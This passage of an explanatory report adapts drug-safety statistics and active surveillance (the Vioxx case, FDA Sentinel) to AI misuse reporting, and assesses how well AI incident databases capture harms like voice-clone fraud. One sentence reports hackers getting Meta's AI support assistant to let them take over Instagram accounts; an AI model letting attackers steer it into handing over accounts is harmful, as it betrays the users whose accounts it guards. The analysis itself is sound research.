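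Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) proved this result for drugs in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*. They also showed that underreporting does not cancel when it is specific to one pairing of drug and reaction. In their example, patients on chemotherapy expect hair loss and rarely report it, whereas patients who take terbinafine for a nail fungus, a mostly cosmetic problem, report it fairly often. A ratio that compares the two drugs will make terbinafine look worse than it is.

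Even when the factors cancel, missing reports make the odds ratio less precise. If people had reported only a tenth as many cases, the table would contain 3, 17, 10 and 170 reports. The odds ratio would still be 3.0, but the confidence interval would run from 0.75 to 12, and system X would no longer stand out. Nobody could work out from the ratio that there were 40,300 cases, because the ratio would be 3.0 at any reporting fraction.

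### Publicity and masking

Suppose a news programme reports on voice-clone fraud committed with system X, and 15 of the 30 reports come from victims who would otherwise have kept quiet. Without those 15 reports, voice-clone fraud would make up 15 of 185 reports on X, or 8.1%, and the proportional ratio would be about 1.5. The odds ratio would also be 1.5, with an interval from 0.85 to 2.6, so the whole signal would be due to the programme.

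This seems to have happened in the Netherlands with antihistamines, which people take for hay fever. De Bruin, van Puijenbroek and colleagues examined 24,414 Dutch reports of side effects, including 737 of disturbed heart rhythm, in *Non-sedating antihistamine drugs and cardiac arrhythmias*. In early 1998 the Dutch government made two of these drugs prescription-only because of the danger to the heart, which the press covered widely. The odds ratio linking the drugs to rhythm disturbances was 1.37 before 1998, too low to rule out chance, and 4.19 afterwards. The risk was real but very small, about one case in 57,000 prescriptions by an earlier estimate. The odds ratio probably tripled because of the publicity, since there is no obvious reason for the risk itself to have risen at the same time.

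Publicity about a product in general should do less damage, because it acts like a system factor. A second Dutch case partly supports this. In March 2007 a television programme with about two million viewers raised doubts about statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients sent the national centre 251 reports on statins in the next four months, up from 30 in the previous four. *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2010) found a strong correlation (0.83) between the odds ratios for individual reactions before and after the programme.

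That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would be just as high if every ratio had doubled. It is more useful to compare the kinds of reaction that patients reported. Muscle pain and joint pain, which the programme had mentioned, made up a significantly larger share of the statin reports afterwards. The share for memory problems, also mentioned, did not change significantly, but there were only 4 such reports before the programme and 16 after, too few to rule out a large increase.

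Reports about another product can also hide a signal. Suppose that 60 of the 100 voice-clone reports in the comparison group concern system Y, which has 200 reports in all. Without Y, the comparison group has 40 voice-clone reports out of 1,600, or 2.5%, and the proportional ratio for system X rises from 2.7 to 6.0. Drug safety researchers call this masking. It was a concern in *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, because one drug, methylphenidate, accounted for 51.3% of the reports in the comparison group. The study therefore repeated the analysis with different comparison groups. It notes that serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases. Masking could be more common in AI data, which have fewer reports, many of them probably about a few well-known chatbots.

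### How much earlier the ratios find drug reactions

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested the proportional ratio on real reports. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 532 reactions to the official product information of 191 medicines, and 405 of these were medically important. The agency checked its database to see when the ratio would first have crossed the threshold for each of the 405.

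| Result of the screening | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before regulators raised the problem | 217 | 53.6% |
| Flagged afterwards | 79 | 19.5% |
| Not flagged during the study period | 109 | 26.9% |

The ratio flagged 217 reactions first, by an average of 2.45 years, which is a large gain given how long regulators usually take to act. The screening also produced 1,561 signals that needed a closer look, or 7.2 for every reaction found early. A drug regulator has staff to do that work and can go back to the doctor who sent the report. The agency concluded that the method should supplement the older ways of finding problems, not replace them.

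The test's list of real reactions included only those that regulators had eventually accepted, so the test cannot measure how many reactions both the statistics and the regulators missed.

New kinds of harm take longer to detect than familiar ones. Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, followed six drugs after their launch in the United States. Signals took 2 to 10 months to appear for known reactions and 19 to 44 months for unknown ones, presumably because doctors report what they have learned to look for. An unknown fraud technique would also take longer to detect, and an AI model may no longer be on sale after 44 months.

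### Comparing groups of people instead of products

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses reports about a single system to find out whether it harms some groups more than others. The method is meant mainly to detect discrimination, for example by software that decides on loans. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who deal with the system.

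People over 70 might make up 20% of a population but send in 35% of the reports, which is 1.75 times their share. They may suffer more harm, or they may simply complain more. To separate the two explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. It differs from a reporting fraction because it also counts mistaken reports. The following relation then holds:

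share of reports / share of population = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / overall ratio).

Relative risk means the group's risk of harm divided by the average risk. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the overall ratio, its relative risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so people over 70 would suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average. If the group's ratio could be as high as 1.75 times the overall one, the bound drops to 1, and the reports no longer show that the group's risk is above average. The analyst can't tell from the reports which figure is right, and needs a survey or other outside evidence about who complains.

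*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* uses similar reasoning to get an upper limit on a drug's risk. One condition is that people report the reaction being studied more readily than the drug's other reactions, which is plausible for serious harm.

#### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an authority wants to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence is good enough. If it repeated an ordinary statistical test after every report, it would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level (10% in their experiments).

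One of these tests works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from the group being tested. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect to make money only if the group is overrepresented by more than the chosen factor. If it isn't, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. If the analyst tests 29 groups at once and raises an alarm only at $290, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%.

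Dai and colleagues tried the tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The betting test, given the reports in the order they arrived, flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

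Dai and colleagues knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis. In early 2021, an analyst would have needed the first published case reports to choose it from among all the possible side effects. Their test also did not account for myocarditis that would have occurred without the vaccine.

The mortgage experiment was harder and better shows where the method can go wrong. Dai and colleagues took real American loan data from 2019, in which an earlier investigation had found racial disparities, and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt. Nobody had filed reports about these refusals, so they simulated reports under different assumptions about who complains. In one version, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, and only 10% of those with the worst finances did. In another, they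 reversed these percentages.

With the threshold set at 1.2 times a group's expected share, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports in the favourable version and 403 in the reversed one. The groups it flagged first had true relative risks of about 1.7 in both versions. With the threshold at 1.8, the favourable version needed more than 16,000 reports. Detecting small differences between small groups therefore takes far more reports than any AI incident database contains.

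A quicker but less strict test gave the most worrying result. In the reversed version, at a factor of 1.6, it flagged groups after an average of 271 reports, but their true relative risk was only 1.05. These groups were overrepresented in the reports mostly because they complained more. To conclude from a factor of 1.6 that the relative risk is at least 1.2, the analyst must assume that no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than a third above the overall ratio. In this simulation, the highest was 2.7 times the overall ratio.

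### What AI reports lack

No published study appears to have calculated a proportional reporting ratio or a reporting odds ratio from reports of AI misuse. *Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance* proposes adapting drug safety methods to AI but analyzes no reports. In the closest work with real data, Abraham and colleagues model rates and delays in the AI Incident Database. Their model includes Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention. This could help correct for publicity about deepfakes in general, but publicity about one harm from one product can distort the ratios most.

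The most basic obstacle is that a report can't go in the table unless it names a product. Ingrid doesn't know which program cloned her grandson's voice, and many public records of misuse don't name a company either. If names were missing at random, the analyst would just have fewer reports. But suppose system X puts an inaudible watermark in its audio, which lets investigators trace twice as many of its cloned voices. The first cell would double from 30 to 60 while the other three stayed the same, so the odds ratio would double too. X's developer would then look worse than if it had not added the watermark.

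The columns of the table need standard harm codes. Drug regulators code reactions with MedDRA, an international medical dictionary, and the European Medicines Agency considers such a scheme necessary for automated screening. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two public collections of AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and found that they record different fields and structure them differently. The lack of standard codes is probably the easiest gap to close, since Abraham and colleagues used incidents that a language model had already sorted into a common set of categories. But the categories would have to be narrow, because a single code for "fraud" would combine cloned voices with fake investment websites.

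Choosing a comparison group is harder for AI than for drugs. The European Medicines Agency assumes that the comparison reports cover a wide range of products, most of which have nothing to do with the harm. An app that can only produce speech will have a very high ratio for voice-clone fraud when compared with chatbots and image generators, simply because it does nothing but make voices. If 90% of its reports concern that fraud, against 5.6% for other systems, the proportional ratio is 16. Comparing it only with other voice apps would be fairer, but would hide any weakness they all share. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with cancer drugs. A drug that damages the heart can look normal beside other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too.

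Finally, the confidence intervals are valid only if each report is a separate piece of evidence. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, or 4.4 per incident. An analyst who counted reports instead of incidents would count one widely covered fraud several times. If every incident had exactly 4.4 reports, the odds ratio for system X would still be 3.0, but the correct interval would be 1.2 to 7.5 instead of 1.9 to 4.6. Counting incidents solves this only if the database has grouped the articles correctly. The OECD's automated monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage can turn one incident into several entries, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

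AI medical devices come closer to meeting these conditions, although the reports mostly concern faults rather than misuse. The FDA's device database names the product, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* compared 903 devices using international problem codes. The most frequently cited problem, which concerned how people used the device, applied to only 12 recalled devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that much of the information in the same database was missing, inaccurate or vague, so including the right fields on a form is evidently not enough to ensure usable reports.

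A developer could avoid some of these problems by analysing the complaints it receives about its own products, which usually make clear which product was involved. These complaints wouldn't cover competitors' products, so the lower row of the table would have to come from the developer's other systems. A company with a single voice model would have no lower row. It could still use Dai and colleagues' method to check whether older people, for instance, were overrepresented among the victims who complained, as long as it had some idea how much more readily older people complain.

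## Rofecoxib and the search of health records

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Both are common even without the drug, so voluntary reports were poorly suited to revealing the danger. Partly because of this case, the United States built a system that searches health records for signs of harm without waiting for anyone to report it.

### From approval to withdrawal

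Rofecoxib went on sale in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. Merck expected it to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. It tested this in the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or the older drug naproxen. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the patients on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach and bowel injuries but more heart attacks. The results appeared in November 2000.

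The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. The researchers suggested that naproxen was protective. The FDA's advisory committee did not meet to discuss the heart risk until almost two years after the agency approved rofecoxib.

A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo. For every 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease, the rofecoxib group had 16 more heart attacks or strokes. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, nearly four years after the VIGOR results appeared.

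Health records also counted against the naproxen explanation. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* summarises a study of 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease, 2,210 of them fatal. Compared with celecoxib, a similar new painkiller, rofecoxib had an odds ratio of 1.59, rising to 3.58 at doses above 25 mg a day. Naproxen had an odds ratio of 1.14 compared with people who had taken such painkillers only in the more distant past, but the ratio should have been below 1 if naproxen protected the heart.

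### How many people the drug harmed

The largest estimate is about 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* calculates this by applying the trial's rate of 16 extra cases per 1,000 to the more than 80 million people who took rofecoxib.

This figure assumes that every user ran the same extra risk as the trial's participants, who were supposed to take the drug daily for three years. Many users took it for only a few weeks, so the figure is probably too high. However, some users already had heart disease and may have been in more danger than the participants.

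In 2005, David Graham and colleagues also scaled up risks from trials to produce an estimate for the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports their estimate that the drug may have caused on the order of 100,000 cardiovascular events, including 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. If a quarter of all users were American, that would be about 5 events per 1,000 users instead of 16. The true toll is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least three, but even the lower rate is very high for a painkiller.

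### Why the reports did not reveal it

Heart attacks are common, so a doctor could explain one in a rofecoxib user without suspecting the drug. The odds ratio of 1.59 means that for every 100 heart attacks rofecoxib users would have had anyway, they had about 59 more. The drug was therefore responsible for about 59 of every 159 cases, or 37%, and a doctor who blamed the patient's age or smoking would have been right more often than not. The drug was responsible for most cases only at high doses, where its share was about 72%.

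Even complete reporting would not have settled the matter, because voluntary reports do not show how many people took the drug or for how long. Health records do, and researchers later checked what they would have revealed. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* searched European records and found a strong association with heart attacks from the third quarter of 2000, four years before the withdrawal. The databases held only about 5,600 person-years of rofecoxib use for that year. (A person-year is one person taking the drug for a year, or two people taking it for six months each.)

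The relative risk in that search was 4.5, far above the 1.59 in the comparison with celecoxib. Part of the difference may be because people who need a new arthritis drug are often older and sicker than average. The researchers also knew in hindsight which drug and which illness to look for. The search would have given an analyst in 2000 a good reason to investigate rofecoxib, but not a reliable estimate of its danger.

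### How Sentinel works

Public outcry over Vioxx led to demands for better ways to detect side effects, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health data. The agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008, starting with a pilot. The system became fully operational in 2016, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System's Data Network*.

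Active surveillance means searching for harm in a defined population or data source without waiting for reports. Vaccine researchers had already shown that it could work. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink combined the records of four American health plans to follow children under six. The researchers knew who belonged to each plan, so they could calculate how often an illness followed a vaccination.

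Sentinel uses the same idea on a much larger scale, mostly with insurance claims. An insurer pays for prescriptions, doctor's visits and hospital stays, so its claims cover nearly all of a member's care for as long as the person stays enrolled. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) explains how an analysis runs:

1. Each insurer converts its data into a common format, with the same tables and codes for enrolment, prescriptions, diagnoses and so on.
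2. The operations center writes one program and sends it to all the insurers taking part.
3. Each insurer runs the program on its own computers and sends back only summary results.
4. The center combines the summaries into a report for the FDA.

Individual patient records never leave the insurer. In April 2024 the network covered 128.7 million people whose insurers were still adding data. Including older records, it had 371 million patient identifiers, though a person who changes insurers can have more than one.

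Suppose the insurers' summaries add up to 960 heart attacks in 100,000 person-years for a new painkiller, and 1,200 in 200,000 person-years for an older one. The rates are 9.6 and 6 per 1,000 person-years, so the new drug's rate is 1.6 times as high, about the same ratio as for rofecoxib and celecoxib. If the FDA had only doctors' reports of 5% of the new drug's cases, it would have 48 reports and couldn't calculate a rate from them. The analyst still has to adjust for differences in age and health between the two groups of patients, and Sentinel's programs include tools for this.

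### Testing again as the data grow

Insurers keep adding data, so an analyst can repeat the comparison every few months. As with tests repeated after every report, this adds to the risk of a false alarm. One ordinary test at the 5% level raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless drugs, but ten tests on steadily growing data do so for about 19%. (Ten unrelated tests would give 40%, but here each test reuses the earlier data.)

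The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at each test. If the analyst plans ten tests and uses a significance level of about 1% for each, the chance of at least one false alarm stays near 5%.

Vaccine researchers often use a method that lets them test continuously, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. It compares the number of cases so far, n, with the number expected if the product is harmless, μ. When n is larger than μ, the strength of the evidence is

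n × ln(n/μ) − (n − μ).

The analyst raises an alarm if this value crosses a limit, which is set so that a harmless product has only a 5% chance of ever crossing it during the planned surveillance. If the surveillance will run until 50 cases are expected, the limit is about 3.8. If 10 cases are expected so far, the value is 3.2 with 19 observed cases and 3.9 with 20, so the alarm comes at the 20th case. A single test at that point would have required only 16 cases. Continuous testing requires more cases at any given moment, but it can raise the alarm long before a single test at the end of the study.

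These limits protect only against chance. If the people who take a drug are sicker to begin with, the count will eventually cross any limit, even if the drug is harmless.

The FDA has built repeated testing into Sentinel's standard tools and tried it on COVID-19 treatments. The Sentinel Operations Center concluded from this that the system's data and tools were well suited to the task.

### What Sentinel has found, and how long it took

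A safety question put to Sentinel can take years to answer. The FDA approved ustekinumab, a drug that suppresses the immune system, for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, in September 2016. It planned to use Sentinel to check for serious infections. The analysis was finished in 2023 or 2024 (the Sentinel Operations Center gives both years), at least six years after approval. The FDA decided that the existing warning on the label was adequate.

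Much of the wait in such cases is for enough patients to take the drug. From 2022 to 2024 the FDA had safety studies of this kind planned or running for 12 drugs, and for seven of them it was still monitoring whether use was high enough for a study. Active surveillance removes the delay in reporting, but it cannot detect a harm until enough people have been exposed.

Questions about a widely used drug can be answered faster. In October 2020 the National Institutes of Health advised doctors not to give systemic corticosteroids to patients with mild or moderate COVID-19. The FDA then searched Sentinel and Medicare records and found that many doctors were still prescribing them to these patients. Among patients outside hospital, 9.4% in Sentinel and 16.4% in Medicare received the drugs within 14 days of diagnosis. The finding contributed to a national health advisory in April 2022, 18 months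 after the original advice. The analysis measured how doctors used the drugs and did not count the patients harmed by them.

Sentinel completed 784 analyses from 2016 to December 2025, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies. These analyses contributed to 12 label changes and one product withdrawal. Often the FDA concludes that it does not need to act, as it did after 17 studies from 2022 to 2024.

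Sentinel has been better at checking suspicions than at raising new ones. Since 2022 the FDA has also used it to scan large numbers of diagnoses for unexpected increases, without choosing a harm in advance. By the end of 2024, two of these scans had produced alerts that the agency investigated, and it closed both without a full evaluation. By contrast, the warning that beta-blockers can cause dangerously low blood sugar in children began with a published report about one infant. The FDA then used Sentinel to study how many children took these drugs and how often the problem occurred.

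### The questions Sentinel could not answer

Before the FDA can order a company to study certain serious risks, it must decide whether Sentinel could be used to study them instead. A Sentinel System (2024) workshop presentation reports that the FDA judged Sentinel insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns (59.6%) between 2016 and 2021. That leaves 133, which is the number the FDA evaluated with Sentinel according to *Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)*, by Maro, Nguyen and colleagues. By the end of the period, the FDA had reached a decision on 54 of those 133, or 16% of the original 330.

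For 2022 to 2024, the Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons, leaving out concerns about pregnancy. One concern can have several reasons.

| Why Sentinel was insufficient | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Missing clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Billing codes could not identify the condition adequately | 43 |
| No validated way to find the condition from codes | 25 |
| Needed details from doctors' notes | 25 |
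| Patients not followed for long enough | 25 |
| Needed a link to another data source | 21 |
| No record of medicines bought without a prescription | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

Lack of detail was a far more common problem than lack of patients. An insurer needs to know that a member had a blood test because it pays for the test, but it does not need the result. Patients also change insurers, which makes it hard to study cancers that appear years after treatment.

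Some of these gaps would have mattered for rofecoxib. Naproxen and aspirin are available without a prescription, so an analyst would have missed some of the people taking them. There may be no hospital claim for a person who dies of a heart attack at home, and Sentinel's Medicare and Medicaid data were not linked to the national register of deaths until 2024.

The FDA has tried to fill the gaps by linking claims to electronic medical records, which contain test results and doctors' notes. These linked records cover about 25 million people, far fewer than the claims alone cover.

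### Sentinel in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, FDA officials told drug companies that they wanted money to maintain Sentinel, not to expand it. They also described a planned successor, Sentinel 3.0, which would replace the distributed network with a central platform. FDA staff, rather than contractors, would run the analyses. Central storage would give the agency more direct access to the data, but it would end the arrangement in which insurers keep their own records.

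The existing system has continued in the meantime. In March 2026 the FDA awarded a $31.7 million contract to Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, which already ran the system (FDA, 2026). OrangeSlices AI's *Point32Health subsidiary awarded $32M FDA Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* gives the contract's length as 18 months, which would keep the current version running until about September 2027.

### What active surveillance needs

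Active surveillance requires a defined population and records of exposure and outcomes. Sentinel gets the population from insurers' membership lists, which show who could have appeared in the data and when. Pharmacy claims show who received a drug, and medical claims show who became ill, whether or not a doctor suspected the drug. An analyst can link all three by membership number and count the heart attacks among people who took rofecoxib.

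AI misuse is harder to study in this way because the person who uses the product is usually not the person it harms. A voice company's usage logs might include the account used by the fraudster who called Ingrid, and her bank's records include the $6,000 transfer, but no shared number connects the two. The developer of an open-weight model would not even have the logs.

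## AI incident databases compared with mandatory crash records

Without records that link AI products to the victims of their misuse, researchers mostly rely on three public databases of news reports: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and a repository called AIAAIC. For most kinds of harm, there is no fuller record to check these databases against. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires the companies that test them to report collisions.

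### How the databases collect incidents

To start the AI Incident Database, its compilers ran a series of Google searches and read the promising links in the first three pages of results. Today anyone can submit an article through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system.

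Editors at the AI Incident Database check, among other things, whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and whether an article about a lawsuit concerns an event they have already entered. Ingrid's case could fail the first check because a human impersonator might have made the same call.

Editors must also decide how much to put into one entry. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe this difficulty from their own work on the database in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The database counts a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, as one entry, and does the same for a long disinformation campaign in which Kremlin-linked groups used generative AI to spread many separate falsehoods in Latin America.

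The OECD monitor uses software for most of this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The grouping covers only four days, so a fraud, the arrest and the trial may appear as three incidents. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a method that applied only until November 2024, so in trends over several years, a jump or fall around that date may come from the new method.

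AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AI Incident Database, with manual submissions and reviews. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), requires a "sudden" event that becomes public, so it tends to leave out slow harms.

### Size and skews

Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three databases in September 2026. They removed OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to actual harm, and combined entries about the same event. This left 9,001 incidents recorded since January 2016. The two hand-edited databases contributed 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 (68%) came only from the OECD monitor.

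Language models did most of the sorting. In a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels, such as the type of harm, closely matched a human coder's. That check did not test whether the model had found every duplicate, so the true number of separate incidents may be lower than 9,001.

Duplicates and general articles can inflate a count of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Of the 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three were general stories. These cases are faults rather than misuse, but counts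 of misuse could be inflated in the same way, because newspapers also write general stories about deepfake fraud.

Some of those general stories start with the databases. In 2026 Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, wrote on its blog that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, The Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

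The AI Incident Database also depends on very few people. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 articles in the database as of March 2025. A handful of people had each submitted hundreds of articles, while most contributors had submitted only one. The most active contributors were current or former editors. If one of them spent a month looking for voice-clone fraud, the number of entries about it would rise even if the fraud had not become more common.

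Money and time also limit incident databases. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the databases rely mainly on public reports, volunteer data entry, and irregular donations.

### From the start of a harm to the public record

Allmendinger and colleagues searched the records for when each harm began and found a date for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Where both dates were known, the incident's date in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began. The middle half of the lags ranged from 5 to 485 days.

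This is a publication lag, not the developer's detection lag, so it does not show when, or whether, a developer found out.

The 117-day figure is also less exact than it looks. If a record gives only the year in which a harm began, Allmendinger and colleagues count from 1 January. A fraud that began in October 2024 and appeared in a database that December would then have a lag of eleven months instead of two. The 4,725 incidents without a start date could have shorter or longer lags than the rest. The date may be missing because a journalist saw no need to give a separate one for a sudden event, or because nobody knows when a long-hidden fraud began.

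### Misuse without a company name

Misuse, which includes fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, makes up 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%). For 1,706 of the misuse incidents (45%), the records do not name any company that provided or deployed the AI system, so a developer cannot tell from them whether its own model was involved.

The other 2,122 records name a company, but it may not be the developer. Allmendinger and colleagues give deepfake scam advertising on Facebook as one example of fraud. A record of such a case may name Meta, which ran the advertisements, rather than the maker of the program that produced the fake video.

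Companies that supply components, such as the general-purpose model inside another company's product, are especially hard to find in the records. When Allmendinger and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with these suppliers included, they added only 53 incidents to the 1,901 they had matched to securities filings, probably because news articles seldom identify the model inside a product.

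### What companies report themselves

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents (1.7%) in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. These filings need to cover only the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single fraud is unlikely to matter much to investors in a company as large as Alphabet.

The 1.7% is therefore not the share of incidents that companies know about or report to the police or a safety regulator. In April 2026, for example, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to let them take over Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. Meta almost certainly knew about this. Its filings had already warned of attacks on its AI systems, and its next filing changed the wording without adding anything about that risk.

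The figure is even less informative about misuse, which makes up only 8% of the matched incidents. It also leaves out companies that did not file with the commission, including OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The AI Incident Database has recorded public responses to incidents since 2023, and its editors hoped that developers would submit their own. Richards and colleagues found responses for 48 of the 962 incidents, but no developer or deployer appeared to have submitted one directly. Of the 163 articles attached to those incidents, only five met the database's core definition of a response, and those five lacked the technical detail that other developers would need to learn from them.

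### Self-driving cars in California

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report any collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Companies that don't comply face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| | AI Incident Database | California collision reports |
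|---|---|---|
| Source | News articles | Companies, by law |
| Cases per month | 0 to 4 | 0 to 22 |
| Total | 75 (July 2014 to February 2025) | 793 |
| Area | California and elsewhere | California |
| After Cruise stopped driving in October 2023 | Slight rise | Cruise's reports fell from 6–8 a month to almost none |

The monthly correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. One series therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other.

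Late news coverage does not explain the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the series by up to six months in either direction, the correlation never rose above 0.199, and none of the results was statistically significant. They also sorted the months of each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and direction of the counts. The two series fell into the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. (They date the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but count 85, so the exact period is unclear.)

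The two records can move in opposite directions, as they did after a Cruise driverless taxi reportedly struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise then suspended its operations and had almost no collisions to report. In the six months after the suspension, however, the AI Incident Database contained slightly more self-driving incidents than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to heavy press coverage. The rise was too small to rule out chance, but someone who relied on the database alone would not have seen that collisions had fallen.

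### What share of crashes the database contains

The 75 database entries equal 9.5% of the 793 collision reports, or about one entry for every 11 reports. The share of reported collisions that appear in the database is probably lower, because many of the 75 entries have no counterpart in the Californian data.

Some of the database entries describe incidents in other states. Others involve Teslas, which Abraham and colleagues do not count as self-driving because a human was supposed to supervise the car. A few are not crashes, such as an entry about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another about whether Tesla had misrepresented its driving software.

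The two counts may also cover different periods. The 75 incidents span more than ten years, while Abraham and colleagues do not give a period for the 793 reports. If those reports began in January 2019, as the monthly comparison does, only some of the 75 incidents belong in the calculation. If the incidents were spread evenly over time, about 43 would fall in that period, which lowers the share to 5.5%.

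Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 self-driving crashes in the United States in 2024. The AI Incident Database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, so it had at most 48 that year, which gives a similar limit of 9% of the crash count.

The database therefore has an estimated one entry for every 10 to 20 collisions. This is a ratio of two totals. Finding the actual share of collisions recorded in the database would require matching cases one by one, as Feldman and colleagues did with death certificates. One entry can also cover several crashes, because news reports and investigations often group accidents involving the same car model, as Paeth and colleagues note.

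The missing crashes are probably mostly minor, and the share recorded is likely to be much higher for deaths and serious injuries. It would be a mistake to apply the 5–10% to fraud, because journalists can find out about a collision on a public road, involving a vehicle whose operator is known, far more easily than about a scam phone call to a pensioner. But a fake video of a famous politician may be more likely to reach the news than a minor crash.

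### Why the average delay misleads

Most self-driving incidents could have been reported quickly even though the mean delay is 170 days. For example, if nine out of ten incidents became public after 10 days and the other after 1,610 days, the mean delay would be 170 days and the median would be 10.

Something similar seems to have happened with the real data. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the delays, treating their logarithms as following a bell curve. That bell curve was centred on 2.84, so the median delay was about e^2.84 = 17 days. The fit puts the middle half of the delays between 3 and 98 days, and about 81% of all delays below the mean of 170 days.

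The 17 days are approximate, because the curve fits poorly with the correction for late reports. That correction assumes that 95% of delays were shorter than six months, but according to the curve only about 82% were. Either the curve exaggerates the number of long delays or the correction covered too few months.

How delay was measured could also make it look longer. Each delay was the time between an incident and a report of it, and the 75 incidents had 565 reports. If every report counts, an article about a court ruling two years after a crash adds a delay of two years, even if the first article appeared the morning after the crash.

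Deepfake incidents since 2021 took a mean of 17 days and a median of one day to appear in the press. Self-driving incidents took 10 times as long by the mean and 17 times as long by the median. The factor of 170 comes from comparing the mean for self-driving incidents with the median for deepfakes.

### Is the one-day delay for deepfakes real?

A one-day delay is plausible for deepfakes that spread in public, but deepfakes used for fraud may go undetected for months.

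The median could also be short because of how editors enter dates. If an article does not make clear when a scam began, an editor may enter the article's date instead, which makes the recorded delay zero. A fairly small number of such entries can greatly lower the median.

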